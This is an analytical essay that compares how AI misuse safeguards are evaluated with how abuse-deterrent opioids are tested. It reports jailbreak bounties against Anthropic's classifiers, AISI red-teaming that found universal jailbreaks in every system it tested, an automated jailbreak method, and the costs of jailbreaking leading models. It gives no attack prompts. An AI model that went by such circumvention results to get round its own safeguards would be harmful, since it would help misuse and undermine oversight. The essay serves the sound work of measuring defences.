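Sharma and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to measure how much each safeguard helped. They ran a sample of the testers' prompts against several versions of the model. With no safeguards, 16% of the prompts got a harmful answer. On these prompts, refusal training reduced this only to 14%, while a classifier on the requests cut it to 2%, and classifiers on both requests and answers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% looks low for an unprotected model, probably because testers had disguised their questions so heavily that the model no longer gave the harmful answer.

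### What 183 failures rule out

Even if none of the 183 testers in a bounty finds a universal jailbreak, someone else still might. Suppose each tester works independently and has the same chance, p, of finding one. The chance that all 183 fail is then (1 − p)^183, which is about 5% when p is 1.6%. A higher p would make that result even less likely, so 1.6% is the 95% upper bound on p. Dividing three by the number of testers gives nearly the same bound.

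Among 10,000 attackers exactly like the testers, a success rate of 1.6% would mean about 160 successes, but the real number might be zero. The bounty's results are consistent with either number. Even one successful attacker could let others defeat the safeguard by sharing the jailbreak.

The bound also depends on who is counted and what counts as a success. The better denominator is 183, because most of the 405 people invited hardly tried. Dividing by 405 would lower the bound to 0.7%. If the report that exploited the software error counts as a success, the bound with 183 people rises to about 2.6%.

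Anthropic ran a larger test for a week in February 2025, letting the public attack a model protected by its classifiers, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. It reports 339 participants, apparently counting only people who got past the first question, and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

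This result is compatible with the earlier one. If each of the 183 invited testers had a one in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the bounty would still have ended without a winner 58% of the time. The systems and questions were different, so the two rates may differ, but a test on this scale would often miss a weakness that one person in a few hundred can find.

### Retesting the design

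Anthropic's later results show how much a year of further attacks can change the assessment of a safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems, the first of which is a later build of the 2025 design that refused far less ordinary traffic than the prototype. The paper classes a weakness as high-risk if one attack gets adequate answers to more than five of eight target questions, and as a universal jailbreak if the attack gets adequate answers to all eight.

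| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk weaknesses | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty, but experts outside it found some |
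| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

The top row matters most for readers who remember the 2025 headline, because it shows that a design that had held out for thousands of hours was broken four times after Anthropic tuned it for ordinary use and people attacked it for longer. The figures do not separate the effects of these two changes. The bounty result in the third row could also mislead someone who read it alone. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in that system, but expert red-teamers working outside the programme found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

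The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to compute. Those are large practical gains. Cunningham and colleagues also call it the most robust of the four systems because testing found one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours.

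Finding only one high-risk weakness in the final system is weak evidence for ranking it above the others. If it were as weak as the system before it, testers would find an average of 1.7 high-risk weaknesses in that many attempts, and they would find one or none about half the time. If it were as weak as the 2025 design, they would still get a result this good about 12% of the time by luck. These estimates treat all attempts as equally likely to succeed, which is generous because testers learn as they go. The final system may well be the strongest, and there are good technical reasons to expect that, but the red-teaming doesn't yet prove it.

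A jailbreak that gets past a classifier may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on very hard science questions using two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This is similar to the crushed OxyContin tablet that released only part of its drug. But the loss varied a good deal between the two jailbreaks, and an attacker would look for one that reduces accuracy less.

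### How long an expert needs

Anthropic's figures mostly record how long a system withstood attack. AISI's red team keeps attacking until the system fails, which is closer to the testing the FDA asks for on pills. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that by December 2025 the team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and that these jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's own example requires that safeguards "must prevent" misuse. No tested developer has met that requirement if it is taken literally, though models differ in how long they take to jailbreak.

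AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, asking both for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the later model's. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

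The ratio is calculated correctly, but it compares only two models on one subject, which is among the most heavily defended. The ten-minute attack used a jailbreak that was already public, while testers spent the seven hours inventing a new one. If the first developer had blocked the public jailbreak, the ratio might have been much smaller. AISI calls progress uneven and adds that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

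The time needed to defeat safeguards varies widely by type of misuse and by model. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said in a talk that it took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content (Davies 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). Among the latest models from different companies, Davies said, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Open-weight models were some 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A developer that reports only its time for biology is therefore reporting the area where its safeguards are strongest, and readers learn almost nothing about how well they prevent fraud.

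How well a model resists attack depends more on how much work the developer puts into defence than on how capable the model is. AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on a standard science test and their resistance to attack, with capability explaining about 10% of the variation.

Attack methods have improved too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert time are a less reliable measure of how hard a safeguard is to defeat when a program can do some of the work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the red team still needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

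*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions. The testers found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold between the most and least secure models. This shared test is the closest thing AI has to the FDA's comparator, and it is much more useful to an outsider than separate announcements from four companies.

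That same month OpenAI published a safety document for the GPT-5.6 family. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised it, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to launch, some of them within hours. In FAR.AI's test, however, GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack". Both results can be right, because AISI's testers had extensive access and some inside knowledge of how the system worked, while FAR.AI worked within a budget and used a fixed set of attacks. AISI also tested before launch, when OpenAI could still make repairs. Either result alone would give a misleading idea of how secure the model is.

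### Removing the knowledge

Classifiers and bans are no help with an open-weight model, and its users can also retrain it. One alternative is to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models (small by current standards) from scratch. They gave one model the full training data. For others, they first removed documents about biology that might help with a weapon. The stricter of their two filters removed 8 to 9% of all documents.

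The filtered models did worse on questions about the removed subject and as well as before on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on biological-threat text. Earlier protections for open-weight models had usually failed within several hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments).

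This is a well-designed laboratory test, because the unfiltered model provides an exact comparison. The test also shows that a filtered model, though it lacks the knowledge, can still use it if somebody supplies it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. The questions covered harmless topics that stand in for dangerous ones, so the results measure knowledge rather than anyone's ability to make a weapon.

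In October 2026, AISI reported on filtering in open-weight models that work with proteins instead of text. It found filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable" against further training. Ten thousand steps on one kind of model is therefore not a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

### Testers are not attackers

The figure of 160 successes applied to attackers "exactly like the testers", and real attackers differ from them in several ways.

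Some of the differences make the tests too harsh. Anthropic explained the system's design to its invited testers and told them which of their answers had passed. In the public demonstration, an automatic grader told people straight away whether an answer was good enough. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to follow an answer to find out whether it was right, which is slow and dangerous. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, whereas on its real service it could investigate a user who kept setting them off and then fix the weakness. AISI's red-teamers are specialists, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours.

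Other differences make the tests too easy to pass. An attacker can keep trying after a two-month bounty ends. The invited testers could earn at most $15,000 and were paid once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The ten questions were fixed and varied a lot in difficulty, with only four reports getting through on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest, so a different set could have changed the outcome.

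Anthropic also selected its testers partly for their ethical judgment. This is responsible, but it excludes the people whose behaviour the safeguard is meant to change. The FDA's suggestion of asking people who abuse drugs partly avoids this problem. An AI developer could similarly study what banned users had tried.

Nobody has a correction factor for these differences, and they do not obviously cancel out. A careful developer would therefore report the result along with who the testers were, what they knew, how long they worked, what they could earn, and what counted as success. It could then say that skilled testers needed at least a given number of hours under those conditions. Estimating risk from those hours requires a further model, with assumptions about how many people will try to defeat the safeguard and how long they will persist.

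Red teams can't measure how long real attackers would persist, because red teamers stop when the money or the contract runs out. A safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat would deter someone who wants a scam email quickly, but it would delay a group that has spent a year planning an attack by only a day.

### What drug users did next

Drug users' online discussions of the new OxyContin offer some evidence about persistence. McNaughton, Coplan and colleagues (2014), in *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions*, collected 6.9 million posts written between January 2008 and September 2013 on seven forums about recreational drug use. The new tablet arrived in August 2010. The researchers compared it with Vicodin, a widely abused opioid, and Dilaudid, a strong one that users prize. Some of the researchers worked for Purdue.

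Users quickly reported getting past the new tablet's barrier to tampering. They described 37 distinct methods, 24 of them in the first seven weeks, and at least one person claimed success with 32 of the 37.

Yet relatively few forum posts described using these methods. Of 5,677 posts about the new tablet, 825 mentioned a way of tampering with it and 498 reported that one had worked. Only 128 described snorting the result and 41 described injecting it. The numbers fell over the three years. Overall discussion of OxyContin dropped from between 6 and 8 posts per thousand before the change to 3.5 at the end, while discussion of Vicodin and Dilaudid stayed fairly steady.

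Opinions of OxyContin also became less favorable. Trained readers sorted a sample of posts into those that encouraged abuse of a drug and those that discouraged it. Encouraging posts outnumbered discouraging ones by almost two to one for the old OxyContin, while discouraging posts were slightly more common for the new one. Vicodin and Dilaudid both became more popular by this measure, but McNaughton and colleagues found that the shift came from fewer warnings and not from more praise, which makes it weaker evidence that people were moving to other opioids.

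The forum evidence calls for caution because nobody could check whether the posters were telling the truth, and people who abuse drugs without writing about it do not appear in it. Searching was also difficult because the new tablets carried the letters "OP", which forum users also write for "original poster". Of the posts first sampled for the new tablet, 69% were irrelevant or could not be linked to it. The hardest problem is interpreting the decline in discussion. A method of tampering needs explaining only once, so people may have stopped discussing it once everyone interested knew it. Or they may have lost interest in OxyContin and switched to heroin, which would look the same on these forums.

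Even so, the study shows why laboratory results are a poor guide to what people will do. By the FDA's standard of testing a tablet until it fails, users had defeated this one within weeks, yet many of them seem to have disliked it anyway. The extra trouble may have put them off, even though it was far from enough to stop them. So AISI's record of breaking every model it tests doesn't prove that safeguards deter nobody. A bounty without a winner is equally weak evidence that they deter anyone, since participants were being paid to keep trying.

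## Controlled experiments with volunteers and with real users

Forum posts suggest that many drug users lost interest in the new OxyContin, but the posts alone can't establish that the tablet's design was the reason. A controlled experiment gives better evidence of the cause because researchers randomly assign people to get either the safeguarded product or an ordinary one. Any later difference between the groups should then come from the safeguard or from chance, and researchers can account for chance statistically.

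Drug companies have run experiments of this kind on opioid pills for years. AI researchers have run some too, but usually to test whether a model helps people do something dangerous rather than whether a safeguard stops them.

### How a drug-liking trial works

The volunteers are recreational opioid users who have taken opioids by the route being studied, such as snorting. Most trials exclude people who are physically dependent, and people in treatment for drug abuse, who might relapse.

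In a screening phase, volunteers first take an ordinary opioid and a placebo without knowing which is which, because the trial can only use people who can tell them apart. The FDA described one set of screening rules in 2018, when it asked outside advisers about MNK-812, a fast-acting oxycodone tablet. The company kept only volunteers who rated the ordinary opioid at least 65 out of 100 and the placebo between 40 and 60, with at least 15 points between the two.

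Those who pass then each take the tampered deterrent pill, the tampered ordinary drug and a placebo, on different days and in random order. The MNK-812 trial left about three days between doses. This crossover design compares ratings from the same person, so differences in how much people like opioids matter less.

Neither the volunteers nor the staff should know which drug each volunteer is getting. This is hard to arrange when volunteers snort the drug, because a pill designed to deter abuse may crush into coarser grains or a bigger pile. The FDA suggests using an opaque container with a straw already in it, but accepts that volunteers may still notice a difference.

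Over the next several hours, each volunteer repeatedly marks on a line from 0 to 100 how much they like the drug at that moment. Zero means the strongest dislike, 50 is neutral and 100 is the strongest liking. The main outcome is the highest mark each person gives.

The analysts have to check that the trial worked before they judge the deterrent version of the drug. Volunteers must rate the ordinary drug at least 15 points above the placebo on average. If they barely liked the ordinary drug, their indifference to the deterrent version would not show that the deterrent worked. AI trials need an equivalent check, which the largest AI trial so far would have failed.

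### From a score to a percentage

The FDA also recommends calculating, for each volunteer, how far the deterrent pill reduced liking:

percent reduction = (c − t) / (c − 50) × 100

Here c is the person's peak score for the ordinary drug and t is the peak score for the deterrent version. With c = 90 and t = 75, the reduction is 15/40, or 37.5%. Dividing by c alone would give 17%, which would understate the change because a person who marks 50 already gets no enjoyment from the drug.

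An alternative formula replaces 50 with the person's own placebo score, and the FDA explains why it is misleading. Under this formula, a volunteer who rated the placebo 70 would show a 75% reduction for the same two drug scores, simply because they liked the placebo. About 10% of volunteers rate a placebo above 65 in the main phase, even in trials that screened participants.

OxyContin's label describes a snorting trial in which 30 people took part and 27 finished. Applying the formula to the average scores in that trial, and in trials of two other oxycodone tablets, gives these results:

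| Snorted tablet and comparison drug | Ordinary drug (c) | Deterrent tablet (t) | Reduction in liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New OxyContin against original OxyContin | 94.0 | 80.4 | 31% |
| New OxyContin against oxycodone powder | 89.3 | 80.4 | 23% |
| Targiniq ER against oxycodone powder | 94.8 | 59.1 | 80% |
| MNK-812 against ordinary oxycodone tablets | 82.7 | 77.4 | 16% |

The formula is meant for individuals, and OxyContin's individual results look rather different from its 31% average. Of the 28 people who tried both the new and the original tablet, 12 showed no reduction in liking, while 8 showed a reduction of at least half.

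In its 2015 guidance, the FDA suggested testing whether more than half of the volunteers reach a reduction set in advance. OxyContin would have failed at a threshold of 30%, because only 10 of the 28 volunteers reached it. But the FDA had already approved the company's claim in 2013. The label describes the new tablet's scores as "numerically lower" and gives no significance test, although an FDA memo calls this trial pivotal to the claim.

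Some of the effect was physical, as granules fell out of the nostrils of ten of the volunteers who snorted the new tablet and two of those who snorted the old one. That may well put off users at home too, but they aren't limited to one measured dose.

Targiniq ER, which combines oxycodone with an antagonist, did far better, with nearly three-quarters of its volunteers showing a reduction in drug liking of at least half. Yet the labels of both drugs contain the same prediction, that their properties are "expected to reduce abuse" by snorting. A doctor who read only that sentence could not tell whether the reduction was 23% or 80%. It would be useful to know whether the bigger drop in liking led to a bigger drop in abuse, but by 2018 the FDA listed Targiniq as discontinued.

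### What liking leaves out

The MNK-812 trial also shows that the choice of question matters. Volunteers' peak liking was slightly lower for the snorted tablet than for ordinary oxycodone, and the difference was statistically significant. But the trial could not establish that the reduction was as large as 10%, so the tablet was close to a failure on this measure.

Later, the researchers asked the same people whether they would take the drug again. Snorted MNK-812 scored 46, just below neutral, compared with 77 for the ordinary tablet. The volunteers had enjoyed it at its peak but, on average, did not want to take it again. The oral study of Arymo ER had found the opposite pattern.

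The FDA treats momentary liking as the main measure because it seems to correlate most directly with the potential for abuse. That is a reasonable default, but asking whether someone would take the drug again is closer to the decision they face when considering whether to buy it next week. If a safeguard passes on one measure and fails on the other, a regulator has to decide how to weigh the two results.

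The same trial also suggested that people discouraged from snorting MNK-812 could easily switch to swallowing it. When volunteers swallowed the tablet whole, they gave it a liking score of 84, slightly above the score for ordinary oxycodone taken through the nose.

In 2015, the link between liking and abuse in the community was unknown. The FDA was also uncertain how changes in blood levels affect liking, and wanted research on it. It had no general answer for how large a difference in liking is clinically significant.

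White, LeCates and colleagues (2015), in *Positive subjective measures in abuse liability studies and real-world nonmedical use*, set out to estimate how far lower scores on these measures would reduce nonmedical use and its healthcare costs. Any such estimate has to account for other differences between the drugs, such as price, supply and reputation. A drug that users rate highly but doctors rarely prescribe may be abused less than a lower-rated drug that is widely available.

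The trials probably also understate deterrence in some ways and overstate it in others. Laboratory staff crush the drug for the volunteers, so the score leaves out any deterrence that comes from the effort of crushing it. But most volunteers are not dependent on opioids, and a person in withdrawal may take a drug that a recreational user would turn down.

### What uplift trials have found

Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices when it evaluated Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials showed notable uplift on acquiring bioweapons and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 in a stricter safety category. This is a good use of an uplift trial because it indicates how much harm there might be for a safeguard to prevent, but it doesn't test the safeguard itself. The paper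 also notes that earlier uplift studies were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory, run by the research organisation Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone.

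The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring out small volumes of liquid to growing cells and producing a type of virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main outcome measure in advance.

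That outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI managed it (5.2%), and so did five people without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to show that AI gave novices no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

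Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the later tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

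The participants' views were less favourable. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The models in this trial had their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial compared AI with no AI and did not directly test whether classifiers work. The results do give a rough limit on how much classifiers could have achieved. If AI multiplies success by 1.42, a perfect safeguard, which leaves people with only the internet, would prevent 0.42/1.42 of the successes, or about 30%. It would prevent 62% at the top of the range, a factor of 2.62, and none at the bottom.

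That calculation assumes the same number of people try with or without AI, but AI might tempt more people to try. It also applies to the models of summer 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift in tasks done on a computer. Their 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or worked on programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use several leading models freely, and others had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, roughly three and a half times higher. The headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds.

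Novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper, and both groups did about equally well. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22%. On several tests, the models did better alone than when novices used them.

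The two trials can both be right, because a model can help a beginner answer written questions even if the beginner still contaminates the cells. A safeguard that blocks the model's answers prevents less harm if the hard part of the task is something else, such as handling the cells.

### What participants said about safeguards

Zhang and colleagues left the models' ordinary safeguards in place and report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty overcoming them. They conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use of AI in biology.

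The evidence is weaker than that because the figure comes from a review of what participants wrote, so it includes people who didn't mention safeguards. The participants were also answering test questions about biology, many of which a student might ask, and nobody was trying to make a weapon. A safeguard that lets such questions through may be working as its developer intended, or it may be failing badly. A comparison group using the same models without safeguards would have helped to show which, but the study had none.

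Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible but misleading answer deters people more than an outright refusal, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The idea is worth testing, but they did not assign participants to receive one or the other. Misleading answers would also harm any honest researcher who received them by mistake.

### A trial of the safeguard itself

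A trial that tested a safeguard would need three groups. One would have only the internet, another an unguarded model, and another the same model with its safeguards. The result could then take the same form as the FDA's formula. If N, U and S are the success rates of these three groups, the share of the uplift that the safeguard removes is

(U − S) / (U − N) × 100

Suppose 20% of people succeed using only the internet, 30% with the unguarded model and 22% with the guarded one. The safeguard removes 8 of the 10 points of uplift, or 80%. The internet group is the baseline, like the neutral score of 50, because a safeguard on a model can't take away what people can find without the model.

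Anthropic's Fable 5 and its less guarded version, Mythos 5, would suit such a trial. An outside organisation would still have to run the trial securely and choose harmless tasks that trigger the safeguards as dangerous ones would.

The formula is meaningless if U is no higher than N, because there is no uplift to remove. This is why the FDA's check on the ordinary drug matters. The Active Site trial was in this position on its main outcome, so adding a group with guarded models would have shown nothing about the guards.

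The required sample size is another obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 10% to 7%, a trial would need roughly 1,350 people in each of the two groups that used a model. Active Site had fewer than 80 per group and kept them in a laboratory for eight weeks. It would be more practical to start with computer tasks, which cost less and showed a much wider gap between people with and without AI.

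Even a very good trial of this kind would leave out motivation. Volunteers don't intend to commit a crime, so the trial can't show whether a twenty-minute delay caused by a refusal would make a real offender give up.

### Warnings on a decoy website

Criminologists have tested deterrence on people who did not know they were in an experiment. In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) studied whether warnings could discourage people from looking for sexual material involving children. They could not lawfully or ethically offer such material, so they used an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography as a stand-in.

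The advertisement appeared on a working bodybuilding website that the researchers had built and promoted to young Australian men. It showed non-pornographic photographs of adult models and linked to the front page of a pornography site that did not exist. Visitors who clicked "enter" on that page saw only a maintenance notice.

The system randomly assigned each of the 419 people who clicked the advertisement to one of five groups. One group went straight to the fake front page, and the others first saw one of four warnings. Of the people who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter, compared with 48% of those who read that the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. A message that police could trace users' internet addresses had a similar effect. Warnings about harm to the viewer or to the people in the pictures worked less well, though more people turned back than with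 no warning.

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) repeated the design with a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded sexual images of women. In the unwarned group, 60% tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who saw a written warning and 38% of those who saw the same warning with an animation.

These results are the clearest evidence so far that a small obstacle can change what people do online. The participants were pursuing something they wanted, and no one paid them to persist. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that reviews crime-prevention programmes, rates the warnings as effective based on the two trials.

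The rating goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The men had clicked an advertisement on a fitness site, which suggests curiosity more than determination, and a warning probably stops a curious person more easily than a committed one. The researchers also measured only one click on one site, and a man who turned back might have searched for something similar a minute later.

The group sizes in the 2022 trial raise a smaller doubt. CrimeSolutions lists 102 people without a warning and 177 with the written one, which leaves 249 for the animation. The researchers may have planned unequal groups. If they planned equal ones, the imbalance would suggest that some people dropped out of the count after being assigned to a group, which could distort the comparison.

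### Millions of warnings on Pornhub

A project on Pornhub in the UK tested warnings on a real service at a much larger scale. From February 2021, anyone whose search suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material saw a warning that such material is illegal, with details of a confidential support service. In March 2022 the project added a simple chatbot that directed people to the same service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined data up to August 2023, by which time the site had shown about 4.4 million warnings.

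The share of searches that triggered a warning fell over that time. About 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one, which Scanlan and colleagues took as a sign that people had stopped such searches after seeing the warning. Very few people sought help through the chatbot, which led to 490 visits to the support service's website from more than two million displays.

Unlike the decoy trials, this project had no randomly chosen group that saw no warning. It also had no data from before the warnings began. Without either, the 82% is hard to interpret. Someone who would have made only one such search anyway would count as deterred. The data tracked browser sessions instead of people, so a user who came back in a private window would look like someone new.

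The best evidence comes from a month in 2023 when the project switched the chatbot off but kept the warning:

| Month | What users saw | Searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only | 0.088% |

The rate was lowest when the chatbot was on, and Scanlan and colleagues found the differences statistically significant. But the rate also fell by about 13% between the two Julys without the chatbot, so something else was changing it by about as much as the chatbot appeared to. The project had rewritten the warning twice in the spring of 2023, which may partly explain this fall.

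The chatbot may well have helped. The long decline is consistent with a warning that works, but also with users learning which words to avoid or moving to other sites. Scanlan and colleagues say further research is needed to find out whether people went elsewhere, including to the dark web.

Pornhub could have measured the chatbot's effect far better, at almost no extra cost, by withholding the chatbot from a random tenth of these users while still showing everyone the warning.

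### Randomising a safeguard across accounts

AI developers could run that kind of trial on their own services, and other companies have run similar ones. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* describes a randomised trial on a platform run by the internet company CyberAgent, in which messages to high-risk players reduced female players' exposure to risks of sexual abuse. In *Mental States*, researchers worked with the Chinese payment service Alipay to test new fraud warnings on people whose transactions looked risky. More than 4 million users got the existing warning, and about 196,000 got one of two new ones. These users were possible victims of fraud, but the same method would suit tests on possible offenders.

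A developer could test whether a warning reduces attempts at fraud by randomly choosing, when an account makes its first clearly suspicious request, whether to add a message to the usual refusal. The message might state that the developer has recorded the request and will ban the account if it happens again. Waiting for a suspicious request keeps ordinary users out of the trial, just as Prichard and colleagues included only men who had clicked the advertisement.

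Experiments could also vary the wording of the message. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* reports a later decoy trial with 474 men in which some messages encouraged people to seek help. An AI developer could compare a message that threatens a ban with one that explains the harm, or with one that offers security researchers a legitimate route.

To test a stricter classifier, the developer would assign some accounts to it and leave others on the current one. Each account has to keep its assignment, because if the system chose a new classifier for every message, a user could resend a request until the looser one let it through. Accounts that share a payment card or a device should go into the same group, since they may belong to one person. People will still pass jailbreaks from one group to the other, which will make the comparison somewhat less accurate.

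Counting blocked requests would be a mistake, because a stricter classifier blocks more by design. The developer needs outcomes that it can measure in the same way for both groups:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Further harmful requests | Reviewers grade a random sample of conversations without knowing the group | Warned users may disguise what they want |
| Harmful help obtained | The same reviewers grade the answers | Few cases, so the trial must be large |
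| Return under a new account | Matching of payment details and devices | Careful users leave no match |
| Harm to legitimate users | Wrongly blocked requests, complaints and cancellations | Many people leave without complaining |

The reviewers should include conversations that no classifier flagged. Otherwise a warning that merely taught people to phrase their requests more carefully would look like a success.

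Trials on common kinds of misuse should be able to find enough accounts. If 20% of accounts normally make another harmful request within a month, a trial would need about 6,000 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%. Anthropic has banned many times that number of accounts in half a year. The analysis should keep every account in the group to which the system first assigned it, including accounts that became inactive immediately.

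A positive result would support a claim about outcomes, such as "this warning reduced repeated fraud requests on our service by a tenth". That is a much stronger claim than any red team can support, but it would still cover only one company's service.

### Who bears the risk in the control group

Volunteers in a liking trial take the risk themselves and agree to it beforehand. A trial of fraud safeguards also puts strangers at risk, because a user in the control group might cheat them, and researchers cannot ask those strangers for consent.

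A developer therefore shouldn't create a control group by removing protections. It can keep the existing safeguards for everyone and add a new one for randomly chosen users. Human reviewers should keep banning serious offenders in both groups. Keeping these protections makes the difference between the groups smaller and harder to detect, but that is an acceptable drawback.

A gradual launch can also serve as a controlled experiment. If a developer needs several weeks to introduce a new classifier anyway, it can randomly choose which accounts get it first. The same approach works when a developer has already decided to relax a restriction, as Anthropic did for some searches for software vulnerabilities. Keeping a random group of accounts under the old rule for a few more weeks exposes nobody to extra danger, although it inconveniences some legitimate users.

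Withholding a safeguard from some users is easiest to defend when the developer doesn't know whether it will do more good than harm. This is often true in cybersecurity, where a stricter filter also blocks people who are repairing software. If earlier tests already show a large benefit at little cost, the developer should give the safeguard to everyone. The developer should also commit in advance to ending a trial early if one group is causing clearly more harm.

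Trials with real users also raise a problem of consent, because telling users exactly what the researchers are testing would change how they behave. The men on the decoy website never learned that they were in a study, and Prichard and colleagues collected no identifying information about them except internet addresses. An AI developer would see whole conversations tied to paying customers, so it has more reason to seek approval from an independent ethics board and to state in its terms of service that it runs such experiments.

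None of these designs would be much use for testing safeguards against biological weapons. Even a short delay in protecting some accounts could be too dangerous, and there are too few real attempts to compare. Testing those safeguards with volunteers on harmless substitute tasks is safer, though it can't show how a real attacker would respond to a refusal.

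## Models that turn test results into an estimate of risk

A developer guarding against biological attacks may know how long its testers took to get past its safeguards, but it has no count of attacks that could show whether the safeguards reduced harm. It can instead try to estimate the reduction from test results. Clymer and colleagues show how in an example safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the purpose is to turn test results into something a developer can use to make decisions. If a developer can translate hours of testing into risk, it can set a threshold in advance and hold back any model that exceeds it.

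### The claim and the tests behind it

The developer in the example claims that its guarded assistant does not raise the expected harm from one class of attacks above a threshold. Expected harm is an average over all possible outcomes, measured in units such as deaths per year or money. Three other claims support this one. First, the assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. Second, the risk from that help stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards work and the developer follows its procedures. Third, the developer will keep the safeguards in place.

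In this calculation, a novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The calculation leaves out experts and well-funded groups, so the developer relies on specialists' judgment that the assistant would not make either much more dangerous.

The same specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route. The developer keeps the set away from the staff who build the safeguards, so they cannot tune the system to it. Red team members then try to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording, using whatever a novice could find or buy. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model gives). This produces a curve for each member that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

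Account bans need a separate test, because a tester who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer bans nobody, but it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. To find out how much time to add, it asks another team to get new accounts past its identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team could not try. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the period it tested.

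### From time spent to people who give up

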